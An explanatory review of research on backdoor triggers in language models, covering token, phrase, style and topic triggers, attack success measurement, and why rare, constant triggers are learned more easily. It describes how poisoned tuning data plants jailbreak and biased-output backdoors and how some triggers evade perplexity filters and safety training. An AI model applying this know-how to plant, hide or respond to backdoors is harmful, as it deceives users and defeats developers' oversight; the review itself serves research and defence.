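# How rare and conspicuous triggers distort results on language-model backdoors

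## What is a backdoor trigger, and which triggers do studies use?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger. Without the trigger, the model seems normal. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trigger and the behaviour occur together and the model learns to connect them. The idea came to language models from image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces it to a 2017 study in which researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images, causing a classifier to misread signs that had stickers.

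In text, the counterpart of the sticker is often a nonsense string such as "cf", which hardly anyone would type by chance. Such strings are easy to work with but unlike most of what people write to a chatbot. How far the results carry over to ordinary names, topics or writing styles depends first on what the experiments measured and which triggers they used.

### Where the poison enters

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a vast body of text. Instruction tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Alpaca, an open dataset that appears often in this literature, holds about 52,000 such pairs. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers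 train a separate reward model to predict those marks, then adjust the chat model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

Much of this data comes from outside sources. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, note that companies collect prompts from their users and that some academic collections accept submissions from anybody. Their attacker can add 50 to 500 examples to a much larger pool but never sees the model's weights. Other studies give the attacker control of the whole training run, and the victim then downloads the finished model. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, to distinguish it from attacks that change only the data.

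### A harmless example, from training to test

Suppose a developer is tuning a cooking assistant on 10,000 questions and answers, and a prankster contributes 100 more. Each of the prankster's pairs has a question containing the string "cf" and a sound recipe that ends with a joke about a cat. These are the poisoned examples. (In preference tuning, the prankster would submit pairs of answers to such questions and mark the one with the joke as better.) The developer then trains the model as usual.

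To test for the backdoor, a researcher takes 200 cooking questions that were not in the training data, inserts "cf" into each, and counts the jokes. If 188 answers end with one, the attack success rate (ASR) is 188/200, or 94%. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, give the general formula:

ASR = (triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's output) / (all triggered test inputs)

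That number is not enough to judge the attack, so the researcher takes three other measurements. The false activation rate is the share of cat jokes when the poisoned model answers the same 200 questions without "cf", so one joke would make it 0.5%. The clean-model baseline is the share of cat jokes when a second model, trained only on the 10,000 clean examples, answers the 200 questions with "cf". It is presumably zero here. Clean accuracy is each model's score on ordinary cooking questions. If the poisoned model scores much lower than the clean one, the attack is easy to notice.

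The baseline matters more when the backdoor behaviour is less unusual, because a clean model may also produce it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tried to make a classifier label negative film reviews as positive. They inserted the trigger only into negative reviews, since a positive label on a positive review would not show that the trigger worked. The unpoisoned model still mislabelled 4.2% of the negative reviews. Opinions are even harder to attribute to a backdoor. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to write negatively about abortion, and 32.0% of its responses on that subject were negative, compared with 10.0% for the clean model.

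Clean accuracy also needs adapting for open-ended answers, because they have no single correct label. Yan and colleagues instead had GPT-4 rate response quality from 1 to 10. Fendley and colleagues propose the term "clean performance", measured with whatever metric suits the task.

### Four families of trigger

The prankster could have chosen something other than "cf".

A token trigger is a fixed token, keyword or string, such as "cf". A natural-phrase trigger is also fixed but uses ordinary wording. For example, a joke might appear whenever a question contains the name "Julia Child". Studies most often use "James Bond", which Wan and colleagues used to make a model classify negative texts as positive.

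A style trigger is a manner of writing or a sentence structure, so it doesn't require any particular word. For example, the trigger could be that a question is written in rhyme. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) changed the verb tense in a film review, turning "Manages to be original" into "Will have been managing to be original". The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes LLMBkd, a 2023 attack by You and colleagues in which a language model rewrites texts into a chosen style that acts as the trigger.

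A semantic trigger is a topic or meaning, however the user words it. If the topic is soup, a question that mentions only broth and a ladle also counts. Yan and colleagues define their trigger by a description, such as "discussing Joe Biden", because nobody can list all the instructions that would fit. They generated 200 test instructions per topic and required them to differ in wording from the training instructions. This precaution is sensible, but most instructions about Joe Biden contain his name, so a model could pass the test by reacting to the name alone. Their other trigger, a request for Python code, is a clearer example of a meaning without fixed wording.

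Researchers have not settled on terms for types of trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts triggers into "syntactic" and "semantic" and counts fixed keywords as syntactic, though a newcomer would expect that word to refer to sentence structure. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, which the attacker produces by a predefined operation on the text, from meta-triggers, which depend on a concept or on syntax. Under their division, "James Bond" and "cf" belong to the same class. This is right about the mechanism, since both are fixed strings, but the two differ a good deal in how often they appear in clean data and how they look on the page.

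### Rarity and conspicuousness

Papers often describe a trigger only as a "rare token", which conflates two properties. A trigger is rare if it seldom or never occurs in the clean training examples, and conspicuous if a reader or an automatic filter would notice it as out of place. Four triggers from experiments on film reviews show that each property can occur without the other.

| | Conspicuous | Inconspicuous |
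|---|---|---|
| Rare in clean data | "cf" in the middle of a sentence | "oh my god!" at the start of a review |
| Common in clean data | "first" where a noun should stand | "James Bond" |

The top row comes from Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*. Sun ran a grammar checker over reviews containing "cf" and similar strings, and it caught almost all of them. He then chose exclamations such as "wow!" and "oh my god!", which were infrequent in the training set but which nobody would find strange in a film review. (He expected the grammar checker to miss these, but he gives no figure for them.)

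*BadNL* uses "first" as one of its fixed triggers. The word is very common, but in the example that Chen and colleagues print, it replaces the last noun, and a reader would notice that the film now "rips off many of its first". "James Bond", by contrast, fits in film reviews, and one of the clean reviews that Kurita and colleagues attacked mentions him.

Rarity and conspicuousness both depend on more than the trigger itself. Rarity depends on which data one counts. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, looked for the triggers of six earlier backdoors in the Alpaca instructions and found them in about 1% of the instructions or in none. One of the six backdoors reacts to mentions of OpenAI, which shows that a trigger can be familiar to the public and common on the web but have almost no clean occurrences (appearances in unpoisoned training data, paired with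 normal behaviour) in the tuning set. Common words can also form a rare combination. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used pairs of everyday words such as "instantly" and "exactly", and trained the model to misbehave only when both were present.

How conspicuous a trigger is depends on the surrounding text. Huang and colleagues measured conspicuousness by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a passage a lower probability. Adding "instantly" to the end of a short instruction about detecting hateful tweets raised the instruction's perplexity by about 374. Adding "exactly" to the tweets themselves raised their perplexity by only 54, as expected, since tweets are already untidy. Conspicuousness also depends on who or what is checking the text. Chen and colleagues tried zero-width characters, which a human reader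 can't see but a program that lists character codes would find immediately.

A trigger's rarity affects what the model learns, because clean training examples that contain the trigger teach the model to behave normally when it appears. Whether anyone notices the poisoned examples or the triggered inputs depends on how conspicuous the trigger is. An experimenter who replaces "cf" with "James Bond" changes both properties, so any resulting difference in attack success, or in how well a defense works, could come from either.

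### How "cf" became a habit

Early triggers included whole sentences as well as nonsense strings. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 attack by Dai and colleagues that inserted an emotionally neutral sentence into film reviews. Kurita and colleagues made nonsense strings prominent a year later. Their attacker altered the weights of BERT, a pretrained model that people commonly downloaded at the time, and the victim then fine-tuned it on clean data for sentiment, toxicity or spam classification. The triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which appeared fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. Adding one of these strings to a short film review was enough to flip the model's classification almost every time in most settings.

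In a less frequently mentioned experiment from the same paper, Kurita and colleagues replaced the nonsense strings with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, to "simulate a more realistic scenario". The attack again flipped 100% of the verdicts, with clean accuracy at 92%. Also in 2020, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* used "James Bond" as the trigger for a sentiment classifier and "Apple iPhone" for a model that generated text. Researchers were thus using natural phrases from the start, and objections to the nonsense strings came just as early. Sun said a person or a grammar checker could easily spot them, and Chen and colleagues agreed.

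These strings nevertheless remained in use. The survey by Zhao and colleagues explains backdoors with a diagram in which "cf" is the trigger. Lyu's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, used "tq", "mn" and "cf" alongside ordinary words such as "completely" and "entirely".

Both lines of work continued in studies of instruction tuning and preference tuning. Wan and colleagues, who share an author with the "Apple iPhone" work, reused its phrases, including "this talentless actor", which they trained a model to treat as a sign of approval. In the same year, Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned RLHF data so that a single word would unlock harmful answers to any prompt. They compared the word to "sudo", the command that gives a user administrator's rights on many computers, and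 the model they released uses "SUDO" as its trigger.

De Muri and colleagues describe several more triggers, most of them from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark of backdoored models. The benchmark's version of BadNets, an attack named after the early image work, inserts one rare token at a random place. Its version of MTBA, an attack by Li and colleagues, uses several tokens from earlier papers, any one of which activates the backdoor. The trigger "Current year: 2024" comes from "Sleeper Agents", by Hubinger and colleagues. De Muri and colleagues' own attack requires several words to appear together, each of them common in ordinary instructions.

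| Study | Year | Trigger | Family | Training stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 2023 | "James Bond", "Apple iPhone", "this talentless actor" and others | natural phrase | instruction tuning |
| Yan and colleagues | 2023 | discussing Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion; requests for Python code | semantic | instruction tuning |
| Rando and Tramèr | 2023 | "SUDO" | token | RLHF |
| Huang and colleagues | 2023 | "instantly" with "exactly"; "consider" with "done" | token (common words, all required) | supervised fine-tuning |
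| You and colleagues (LLMBkd) | 2023 | a chosen writing style | style | supervised fine-tuning |
| Hubinger and colleagues (Sleeper Agents) | 2024 | "Current year: 2024" | natural phrase | supervised fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues (MTBA) | 2024 | several tokens from earlier attacks, any one sufficient | token | supervised fine-tuning |
| BackdoorLLM (its BadNets attack) | 2025 | one rare token | token | supervised fine-tuning |
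| De Muri and colleagues | 2025 | several frequent words that rarely occur together | token (common words, all required) | instruction tuning |

Five of the table's nine rows list token triggers, and two of those five consist of everyday words, so research on post-training backdoors doesn't use only gibberish. But the table is a selection of prominent work and can't show how common each family is in the field. It also doesn't show how well each trigger fits the text around it. For example, "Current year: 2024" is plain English but would look odd at the start of a cooking question.

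### The reasons authors give

The most common reason for using a rare trigger is to avoid accidental activation. Kurita and colleagues argue that a backdoor tied to a word like "the" would activate on unrelated inputs, and somebody would soon notice. De Muri and colleagues say the later attacks they tested used rare triggers for the same reason. Their measurements suggest that a rare trigger helps prevent accidental activation but doesn't rule it out. With no trigger present, the BadNets model gave harmful answers to 2.7% of harmful requests, against about 1% for the clean model, while the "SUDO" model gave them to 12.7%. The SUDO backdoor may have activated accidentally, or the poisoning may have weakened the model's refusals in general. The count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

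Kurita and colleagues had another reason to use rare words. In their setting, the victim would later fine-tune the model on clean data. This would overwrite whatever the attacker had attached to a common word, but a rare word would hardly appear in that data. Someone who poisons the instruction data directly does not face quite the same problem, but the clean examples in the same dataset can still weaken a common trigger.

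Researchers disagree about whether a nonsense string leaves a text's meaning intact. Kurita and colleagues assume trigger keywords that do not alter the meaning of a sentence, and "cf" has no meaning to add. Huang and colleagues object that rare words significantly change an input's meaning, which makes the input hard to get past detection systems. Chen and colleagues want a trigger that overlaps as little as possible with clean data, so that the model's normal performance does not suffer, but they also want to avoid low-frequency words, so that people do not notice the trigger. Phrases made of common words, or common words in an unusual combination, are one attempt to meet both requirements.

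Fixed strings are also convenient to test. Kurita and colleagues could insert "cf" into every negative review in an existing test set and count how many classifications flipped. Yan and colleagues had to generate new instructions for each trigger topic, check that their wording differed from the training data, and write more instructions on neighbouring topics to see whether the backdoor affected those too. Reusing a familiar string also makes it easier to compare a new attack with an old one. Sun used Kurita and colleagues' five strings for his baselines, although he considered them a poor choice for a real attacker.

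## Why does a model learn a rare trigger more easily than an ordinary phrase?

During training, a model's weights are adjusted to fit the examples, and the trigger is only one of many features that could account for the odd answers in some of them. A rare string like "cf" is easy to learn as the trigger for three reasons: hardly any clean examples pair it with a normal answer, training can change how the model represents it without affecting much else, and it is identical in every poisoned example. An ordinary phrase like "James Bond" has only the last of these advantages. Researchers have tested some of these explanations more thoroughly than others, and the results do not all agree.

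### Clean examples that contradict the poison

Suppose the prankster from the cooking example had chosen "Julia Child" instead of "cf". Some clean questions will mention her too, and their answers contain no joke. These clean occurrences weaken the link between the name and the joke. A simple measure is the share of the trigger's occurrences that are poisoned:

s = n_p / (n_p + n_c)

Here n_p is the number of poisoned occurrences and n_c the number of clean ones. Imagine a model whose only input is whether the trigger is present. It must give the joke the same probability, q, for every triggered question. Training maximises the log-probability of the data, n_p·log(q) + n_c·log(1 − q), which is highest at q = s, so the share is the probability this model learns to give the joke.

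| Clean occurrences | s with 100 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed for s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | any number |
| 100 | 0.5 | 900 |
| 1,000 | about 0.09 | 9,000 |

If 1,000 of the 10,000 clean questions mentioned Julia Child, the prankster would need a dataset made up of nearly half poisoned examples to reach 0.9.

This illustration doesn't predict attack success rates. A model that always gives its most probable answer would tell the joke every time if s were 0.6 and never if s were 0.4. The formula also counts every clean occurrence as a contradiction, but in a sentiment task many clean reviews that contain the trigger already have the label the attacker wants.

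Chen and colleagues came close to testing the argument when they used verb tenses as triggers for sentiment classifiers. They first used the future perfect continuous ("will have been managing"), which is rare, and then the present perfect ("has managed"), which is not. The switch reduced the attack's success by about 10% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, 44% of which contain the present perfect. It reduced success by only 0.5% on SST-5, a set of single sentences from reviews, 5.3% of which contain that tense. Their usual procedure added a poisoned copy of every clean text, which would put s at about 0.69 for IMDB and 0.95 for SST-5, so the results go in the direction the formula suggests.

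Their test of the passive voice is less convincing. The attack succeeded on 94.1% of triggered IMDB reviews and 99.8% of triggered SST-5 sentences. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to clean passives, which they found in 3.0% of the IMDB texts and 0.7% of the SST-5 texts. But those figures give shares of about 0.97 and 0.99, which seem too close together to explain a gap of nearly six points. The classifiers also differed. IMDB had an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and SST-5 had a large BERT model. This difference could explain the passive result. It also confounds the comparison of tenses between the datasets, though not the drop within IMDB.

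Chen and colleagues found that rarity gave single words only a slight advantage. They compared "film", which occurs 1,162 times in SST-5, with less frequent words such as "colorful", and attack success stayed above 95% for every word when it was placed at the start or end of a text. If this test also had a poisoned copy of every sentence, there were at least as many poisoned sentences as clean ones containing "film", so s was at least 0.5. The difference might be much larger for an attacker with only a few dozen poisoned examples.

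### How context rescues a common trigger

Real models can use more than whether a phrase is present. Suppose 1,000 clean questions mention Julia Child but only 10 begin with her name, while all 100 poisoned questions do. The poisoned share of questions that begin with her name is 100/110, or about 0.91, while the poisoned share of all questions that mention her is still about 0.09. A model that can use position therefore has an easy pattern to learn. Huang and colleagues and De Muri and colleagues exploited the same fact by using combinations of everyday words as triggers.

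Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that frequent words do rely on such help. When they put each trigger word where it fitted the sentence best, as measured by perplexity, attack success for frequent words fell by about 8% compared with a fixed position, while infrequent words still reached 99.6%. An infrequent word is distinctive wherever it appears, but a frequent word in a natural place looks like any other use of that word.

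Surprisingly, a very common word can be a more effective trigger than a rarer one. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) planted nine words of varying frequency as triggers in BERT, then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 clean Amazon reviews. They measured how many insertions of a trigger it took, on average, to change the model's verdict. "The" occurred 40,124 times in the clean reviews and needed 1.72 insertions, while "useful" occurred 128 times and needed 3.46. The seven words with frequencies in between showed no clear trend.

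According to Shen and colleagues, the backdoor activated only when a text contained enough instances of "the". Their standard procedure inserted a trigger five times into each poisoned text, so the model had probably learned to react to a high density of "the", which is rare even though the word is common.

In a second test, a word's usefulness for the task mattered more than its frequency. "Bad" occurred 931 times in the clean reviews and needed 14.8 insertions, while "one" occurred 3,969 times and needed only 4.28. Learning to judge reviews changes how a model treats "bad" but should have little effect on how it treats "one". A raw count of clean occurrences is therefore a poor measure of the contradiction. However, these experiments test whether a finished backdoor survives later clean training, not how easily a model learns one from a mixture of clean and poisoned data, so they qualify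 the share argument without refuting it.

### An embedding that only the poison changes

A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. This list is the token's embedding, and it is what the later layers receive when the token appears in a text. During training, an example changes the embeddings of the tokens it contains and leaves the others almost alone. (Some models use the same table to produce their output, and in those every embedding shifts a little at each step.)

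If "cf" appears only in poisoned examples, only those examples train its embedding. The embedding can therefore change a lot without affecting how the model reads any clean question. If the trigger is "Julia Child", changing the embedding of "child" also changes how the model reads questions about a child's lunch, and training on the clean answers to those questions counteracts the change.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kurita and colleagues replaced the embeddings of their trigger strings with handmade ones, which shows that an embedding can help carry a backdoor, but not that ordinary training puts it there. Shen and colleagues found that the later layers of their own model held the backdoor and the embeddings contributed almost nothing. They exchanged parts between that model and a clean BERT and compared the outputs on 200 clean and 200 triggered texts. When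 they gave the backdoored model the clean embeddings, its output on triggered texts was practically unchanged, with a similarity of 1.00 on a scale where unrelated outputs score about 0. When they put the backdoored embeddings into the clean model, the similarity to the backdoored output was −0.02.

A rare string can consist of common tokens, in which case it has no rarely updated embedding for poisoned training data to change. One of Shen and colleagues' triggers was "uw", which BERT splits into "u" and "w", both of which occur as pieces of many other words. Inserting "u" alone never activated the backdoor, however often they repeated it. The model had learned the pair, and it did so in the layers that relate tokens to one another.

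Their attack trained the model to produce a fixed internal output and used no instruction data, so backdoors from instruction tuning may be stored differently. But the result shows that a backdoor does not need a changed embedding. LoRA and some other common methods of tuning large models on modest hardware usually freeze the embedding table, and when they do, a changed embedding cannot explain the backdoor.

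Some tokens barely appear even in pretraining, because developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed ways to detect these under-trained tokens and found them in a wide range of models. The title alludes to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that provoked bizarre answers from earlier models. Their results show that some embeddings are close to untouched when tuning begins. Land and Bartolo were not studying backdoors, however, so their work does not establish that such tokens make better triggers.

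A model may well have learned "cf" in pretraining, because people write "cf." to mean "compare" and the two letters turn up in file names and abbreviations. A string can be familiar to the model in this way even if it never appears in 10,000 cooking questions.

### The same signal every time

A fixed string is also easier to learn because it is the same in every poisoned example. The best evidence again comes from Chen and colleagues, who built a trigger and varied how constant it was across texts. The trigger blended one hidden word, the same for all texts, with a word that suited the particular sentence. On IMDB, attack success was almost 100% when the blend stayed close to the hidden word. With equal weights, it was 96.5% when the trigger was at the start of a review and 95.3% when it was at the end. Success fell to 50.3% when the trigger was only the word that suited the sentence. The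 poisoned reviews still had the attacker's label, but they no longer shared a trigger, so nothing in their text reliably distinguished them from clean ones.

Less constant triggers also needed more poisoned data. On SST-5, fixed triggers reached 100% success with 2% of the dataset poisoned. Chen and colleagues had to poison between 3% and 6% to reach at least 90% with three kinds of trigger that varied with the text or hid inside it.

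Constancy gives any fixed wording, rare or common, an advantage over a topic or style. "James Bond" and "Julia Child" are as constant as "cf", which helps explain why natural phrases have worked as triggers since 2020. If the trigger is the topic of soup, the model must connect a question about broth with one about a ladle before it can connect either with the joke. A modern chat model has presumably learned that connection already, while a small classifier from 2020 may not have, so the extra difficulty of learning a semantic trigger could well have shrunk since these experiments.

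### When many odd characters become one token

In some older systems, different triggers could reach the model as the same token. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, had a fixed vocabulary and replaced anything it could not represent with a single unknown-word token. A misspelling, an invisible character and a letter from another alphabet could all become this token.

Chen and colleagues relied on this effect when they used zero-width characters. Any of the 24 characters available to them would turn the surrounding word into the unknown-word token, and the backdoor reacted to that token, whichever character produced it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, found the same with letters that look like ordinary ones but come from other scripts. With 87 poisoned comments (0.3% of the training set) and three letters replaced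 at the start of each comment, they made a BERT classifier pass 97.91% of triggered toxic comments as harmless.

With 3% of the data poisoned, success rose as more letters were replaced, from 83.70% for one letter to 99.45% for four. This is probably because BERT's vocabulary includes some foreign letters, so the tokenizer could sometimes split an altered word into known pieces instead of turning it into the unknown-word token. Replacing more letters makes it more likely that at least one is missing from the vocabulary.

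The unknown-word token combines all the advantages described so far. It was constant, clean text in these datasets seldom produced it, and a reader could see nothing wrong. But the trick depends on the tokenizer. Most current language models can break any character into bytes, so they rarely or never need an unknown-word token. An invisible character may still work as a trigger in such a model, but each one would be a different trigger because it has its own rare sequence of bytes. The near-perfect results from 2020 and 2021 therefore don't show how today's chat models would react to these characters.

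### What statistical theory adds

Counting a trigger's occurrences in clean data works for fixed strings, but many triggers are a matter of degree. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) treats each input as a point in a high-dimensional space and the trigger as a fixed shift that moves the point some distance in some direction. The attacker shifts a share ρ of the training points and gives them all the same label. The attack counts as successful if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs stay comparable to those of a clean model on clean inputs.

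Under certain assumptions about the data, and for a large enough shift, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound:

error on triggered inputs ≤ R/ρ + C·(h/ρ)^α

R is the model's ordinary error on the poisoned mixture, which normally shrinks as the dataset grows. The constants C and α depend on the error measure. The important term is h, the probability that a clean point lies far from the centre of its class along the trigger's direction. If few clean points do, h is small and the model can treat the triggered points as a separate group. The bound for clean inputs has the same form with 1 − ρ in place of ρ, so a trigger direction with little clean data also protects the model's normal performance.

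For a shift of a given size, the best direction is therefore the one in which clean data thins out fastest. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, this is the direction of least variance, and the shift's squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. If clean data does not vary in some direction, a shift of any size in that direction is enough.

A token that never occurs in clean text, such as "cf", resembles this last case, since the feature "contains cf" is zero for every clean example. The theory also supports distinguishing rare triggers from conspicuous ones, because a small shift that may be invisible to a person still succeeds if it points where there is no clean data.

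The analogy is limited because Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger shifts every input by the same amount, and inserting "cf" into two different sentences may not shift a language model's internal representation equally. They also tested only simulated data and images, not text. In their simulation of 100 points, 20% of them poisoned, errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the shift was at right angles to the line between the two classes. This was the direction of least variance, as the theory requires, but it also moved points neither towards the other class nor away from it, so either property could explain the result. In the image experiments, a brighter patch in the corner made a more reliable trigger.

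The theorems on successful attacks also assume that ρ, the poisoned share of the data, stays fixed as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero, as it does in later pretraining experiments where about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor across corpora of very different sizes.

### Ordinary words in a rare form

None of these explanations requires the trigger to be gibberish. A grammatical construction can be as rare as "cf" even if every word in it is common. In *Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Schram (2024) used the future perfect continuous as a trigger, so "I write my thesis" becomes "I will have been writing my thesis". Chen and colleagues had tried the same tense four years earlier. Schram relies on studies of English usage for the claim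 that the tense is rare, and did not count how often it appears in the training data.

The first target was DistilBERT, a small classifier that sorted short texts into six emotions. The backdoor was supposed to make it label any text in the chosen tense as joy.

| Share of training data poisoned | Non-joyful texts in the tense that the model labelled as joy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 38% |
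| 0.5% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 100% |

Accuracy on clean texts stayed at about 93% throughout. Rewriting a sentence in this tense made even the clean model in the top row misclassify it in almost a third of cases, so the 38% in the next row is little evidence of a backdoor. The jump at 0.5% is far too large for this baseline to explain.

Schram then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023, on 100,000 translations from English into five languages, but replaced every Italian translation with a refusal. In the poisoned examples, a request in the rare tense received a real Italian translation. Attack success was 30% with 2% of the data poisoned and 76.8% with 10%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that a large language model learns the trigger as a classifier does, but more slowly.

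At 10% poison, which amounted to half of all the Italian examples, the model correctly refused only about 20% of ordinary requests for Italian, meaning those without the rare tense. The other 80% or so got past the restriction, slightly more than the 76.8% that succeeded with the tense. The model had mostly stopped refusing Italian, and the tense made no visible difference. At 2% poison the restriction seems to have held, because the model's answers to ordinary Italian requests were no closer to real translations than before. The 30% success rate at that level is therefore better evidence of a working backdoor than the 76.8% that the thesis reports as its best result.

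Rarity was not enough here because the poisoned examples all used the rare tense and also asked for Italian. The tense appeared in few clean examples, but the request for Italian was a simpler explanation for an Italian answer, and each additional poisoned example supported that explanation too. The emotion classifier had no comparable alternative to its trigger.

It is also unclear whether the models learned a tense or a phrase. Schram notes that the construction contains "will have been" and says the model picks up these words. If so, the trigger is a fixed string of three common words, as constant as "James Bond" but far rarer in clean data. It was also sometimes conspicuous, because Llama 2 produced the rewritten sentences and some came out like "Uh, you will have been passing out, you know?" Testing the models on questions could show what they had learned, because questions split the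 phrase, as in "What will the capital of France have been being?" A backdoor that worked equally well on questions and statements would depend on more than three consecutive words.

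## How much does the choice of trigger change measured attack success?

To isolate the effect of a trigger, a researcher would have to run two attacks that differ only in the trigger, keeping the same model, target behaviour, number of poisoned examples and test. Two recent studies come close, but both changed other things besides the trigger.

### A fixed sentence against varying wording

In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) tried to make chat models give harmful answers to any prompt that contained the trigger. They used DPO to train open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, on about 75,000 prompts with ranked responses. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of these examples (roughly 750 to 3,750). In each poisoned example, the prompt contained the trigger and the more harmful response was ranked higher.

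One of their triggers was the sentence "Now answer the question." at the start of the prompt, a natural phrase rather than an odd token. They compared it with a prompt-specific trigger, where a language model reworded or extended each prompt differently. The table gives attack success rates on 512 new prompts, both right after poisoning and after further safety training on clean preference data.

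| Share of data poisoned | Fixed sentence | Prompt-specific trigger | Fixed sentence after safety training | Prompt-specific trigger after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 29% | 26% | 22% |
| 3% | 58% | 46% | 37% | 35% |
| 4% | 61% | 49% | 43% | 35% |
| 5% | 63% | 57% | 44% | 47% |

Straight after poisoning, the fixed sentence's attack success rate was 21 points higher than the prompt-specific trigger's at the lowest poisoning rate and 6 points higher at the highest. The prompt-specific trigger needed 5% of the data to be poisoned to do about as well as the fixed sentence did with 3%, and 4% to do about as well as the fixed sentence did with 1%. The attack therefore needed about 1.7 to 4 times as many poisoned examples when the wording varied.

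The size of the gap depends on the judge. A harmful answer has no single correct form, so Pathmanathan and colleagues had a reward model, trained on unpoisoned preferences, score each response with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger lowered the score by more than a cutoff, set one standard deviation above the average difference for a clean model. If a clean model's differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of its responses would pass that cutoff by chance, so 29% is a fairly weak result. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the fixed sentence was still ahead at every rate, but by 25, 6, 16 and 11 points. The gap is widest at 1%, and above that it shows no consistent trend across the two judges.

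The tests also differed between the two triggers. The fixed sentence was the same in training and testing, while the prompt-specific wording was new for each test prompt. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of generalising to new wording, not from the difficulty of learning the backdoor.

The task made a bigger difference than the trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues also used a fixed trigger to poison a text classifier, and the attack succeeded on 68%, 89%, 90% and 94% of inputs at the same four poisoning rates. Those success rates are 18 to 31 percentage points higher than with the fixed sentence when the model had to write a harmful answer. Someone comparing "cf" in a classifier from 2020 with a topic trigger in a modern chat model could easily attribute the gap to the trigger when it mostly comes from the task.

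Defenses changed the ranking. Safety training lowered the fixed sentence's success rate by 18 to 24 points but the prompt-specific trigger's by only 7 to 14. At 5% poison, the two ended up three points apart, which is too small a difference to separate them on 512 prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried two filters. A perplexity check caught a rare word like the one Rando and Tramèr used but missed the fixed sentence. Counting repeated word sequences caught the fixed sentence, but neither filter caught the prompt-specific wording. When they retrained the model to behave normally when it saw known triggers, the prompt-specific backdoor lasted longer, even if the defender had found 1,000 of its triggers.

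### Why the style trigger did badly

The same study tested a style trigger, using a language model to rephrase each prompt informally. The models didn't reliably learn it at these poisoning rates. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that style triggers, which had worked in classifiers, become less effective when the attacker can poison only a little of the data and the model has to generate text.

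However, the setup put the style trigger at a particular disadvantage. The training data also contained informal rewrites with correct labels, which differed from the poisoned ones only in whether the writer seemed to be asking for themselves or for somebody else, so the model had to learn a much finer distinction than informal against formal. The mixtures had one, two or four correctly labelled rewrites for each poisoned one. By the share formula for clean occurrences, informality alone would have a poisoned share of 0.5, 0.33 or 0.2. The fixed sentence apparently had no such counterexamples.

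Style triggers can also work in this setting. When Pathmanathan and colleagues trained the rephrasing model further so that another model could recognise its output, the informal rewrites did plant a backdoor. The weak result is therefore evidence about one carelessly chosen style, and a model might well learn a more distinctive style, such as questions in rhyme, from the same amount of poisoned data.

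### Tokens and topics in a biased chatbot

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* compares trigger families more directly. The attacker's goal was to make Llama-2-7b-chat write with a negative or positive slant about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The researchers assumed that the attacker controls the whole training run, so they could poison from 5% to 100% of the data.

Two of the attacks used tokens as triggers. The composite attack by Huang and colleagues needs several words at once, and EmbedX directly adjusts the embeddings of chosen words. Three attacks used the topic itself as a semantic trigger: Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), by Yan and colleagues, and two simpler versions that used plain supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

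GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by ten. The scores therefore measure average negativity, not attack success rate. A score of 0.48 could mean that all answers were moderately negative or that half were vicious and half harmless. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13. Each range in the table covers two versions of the attack, one of which trained the model to give its normal answer first and then the slanted one.

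| Attack | Trigger | Negativity before defense | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | combined words | 0.17–0.21 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.21–0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VPI | topic | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | topic | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 |
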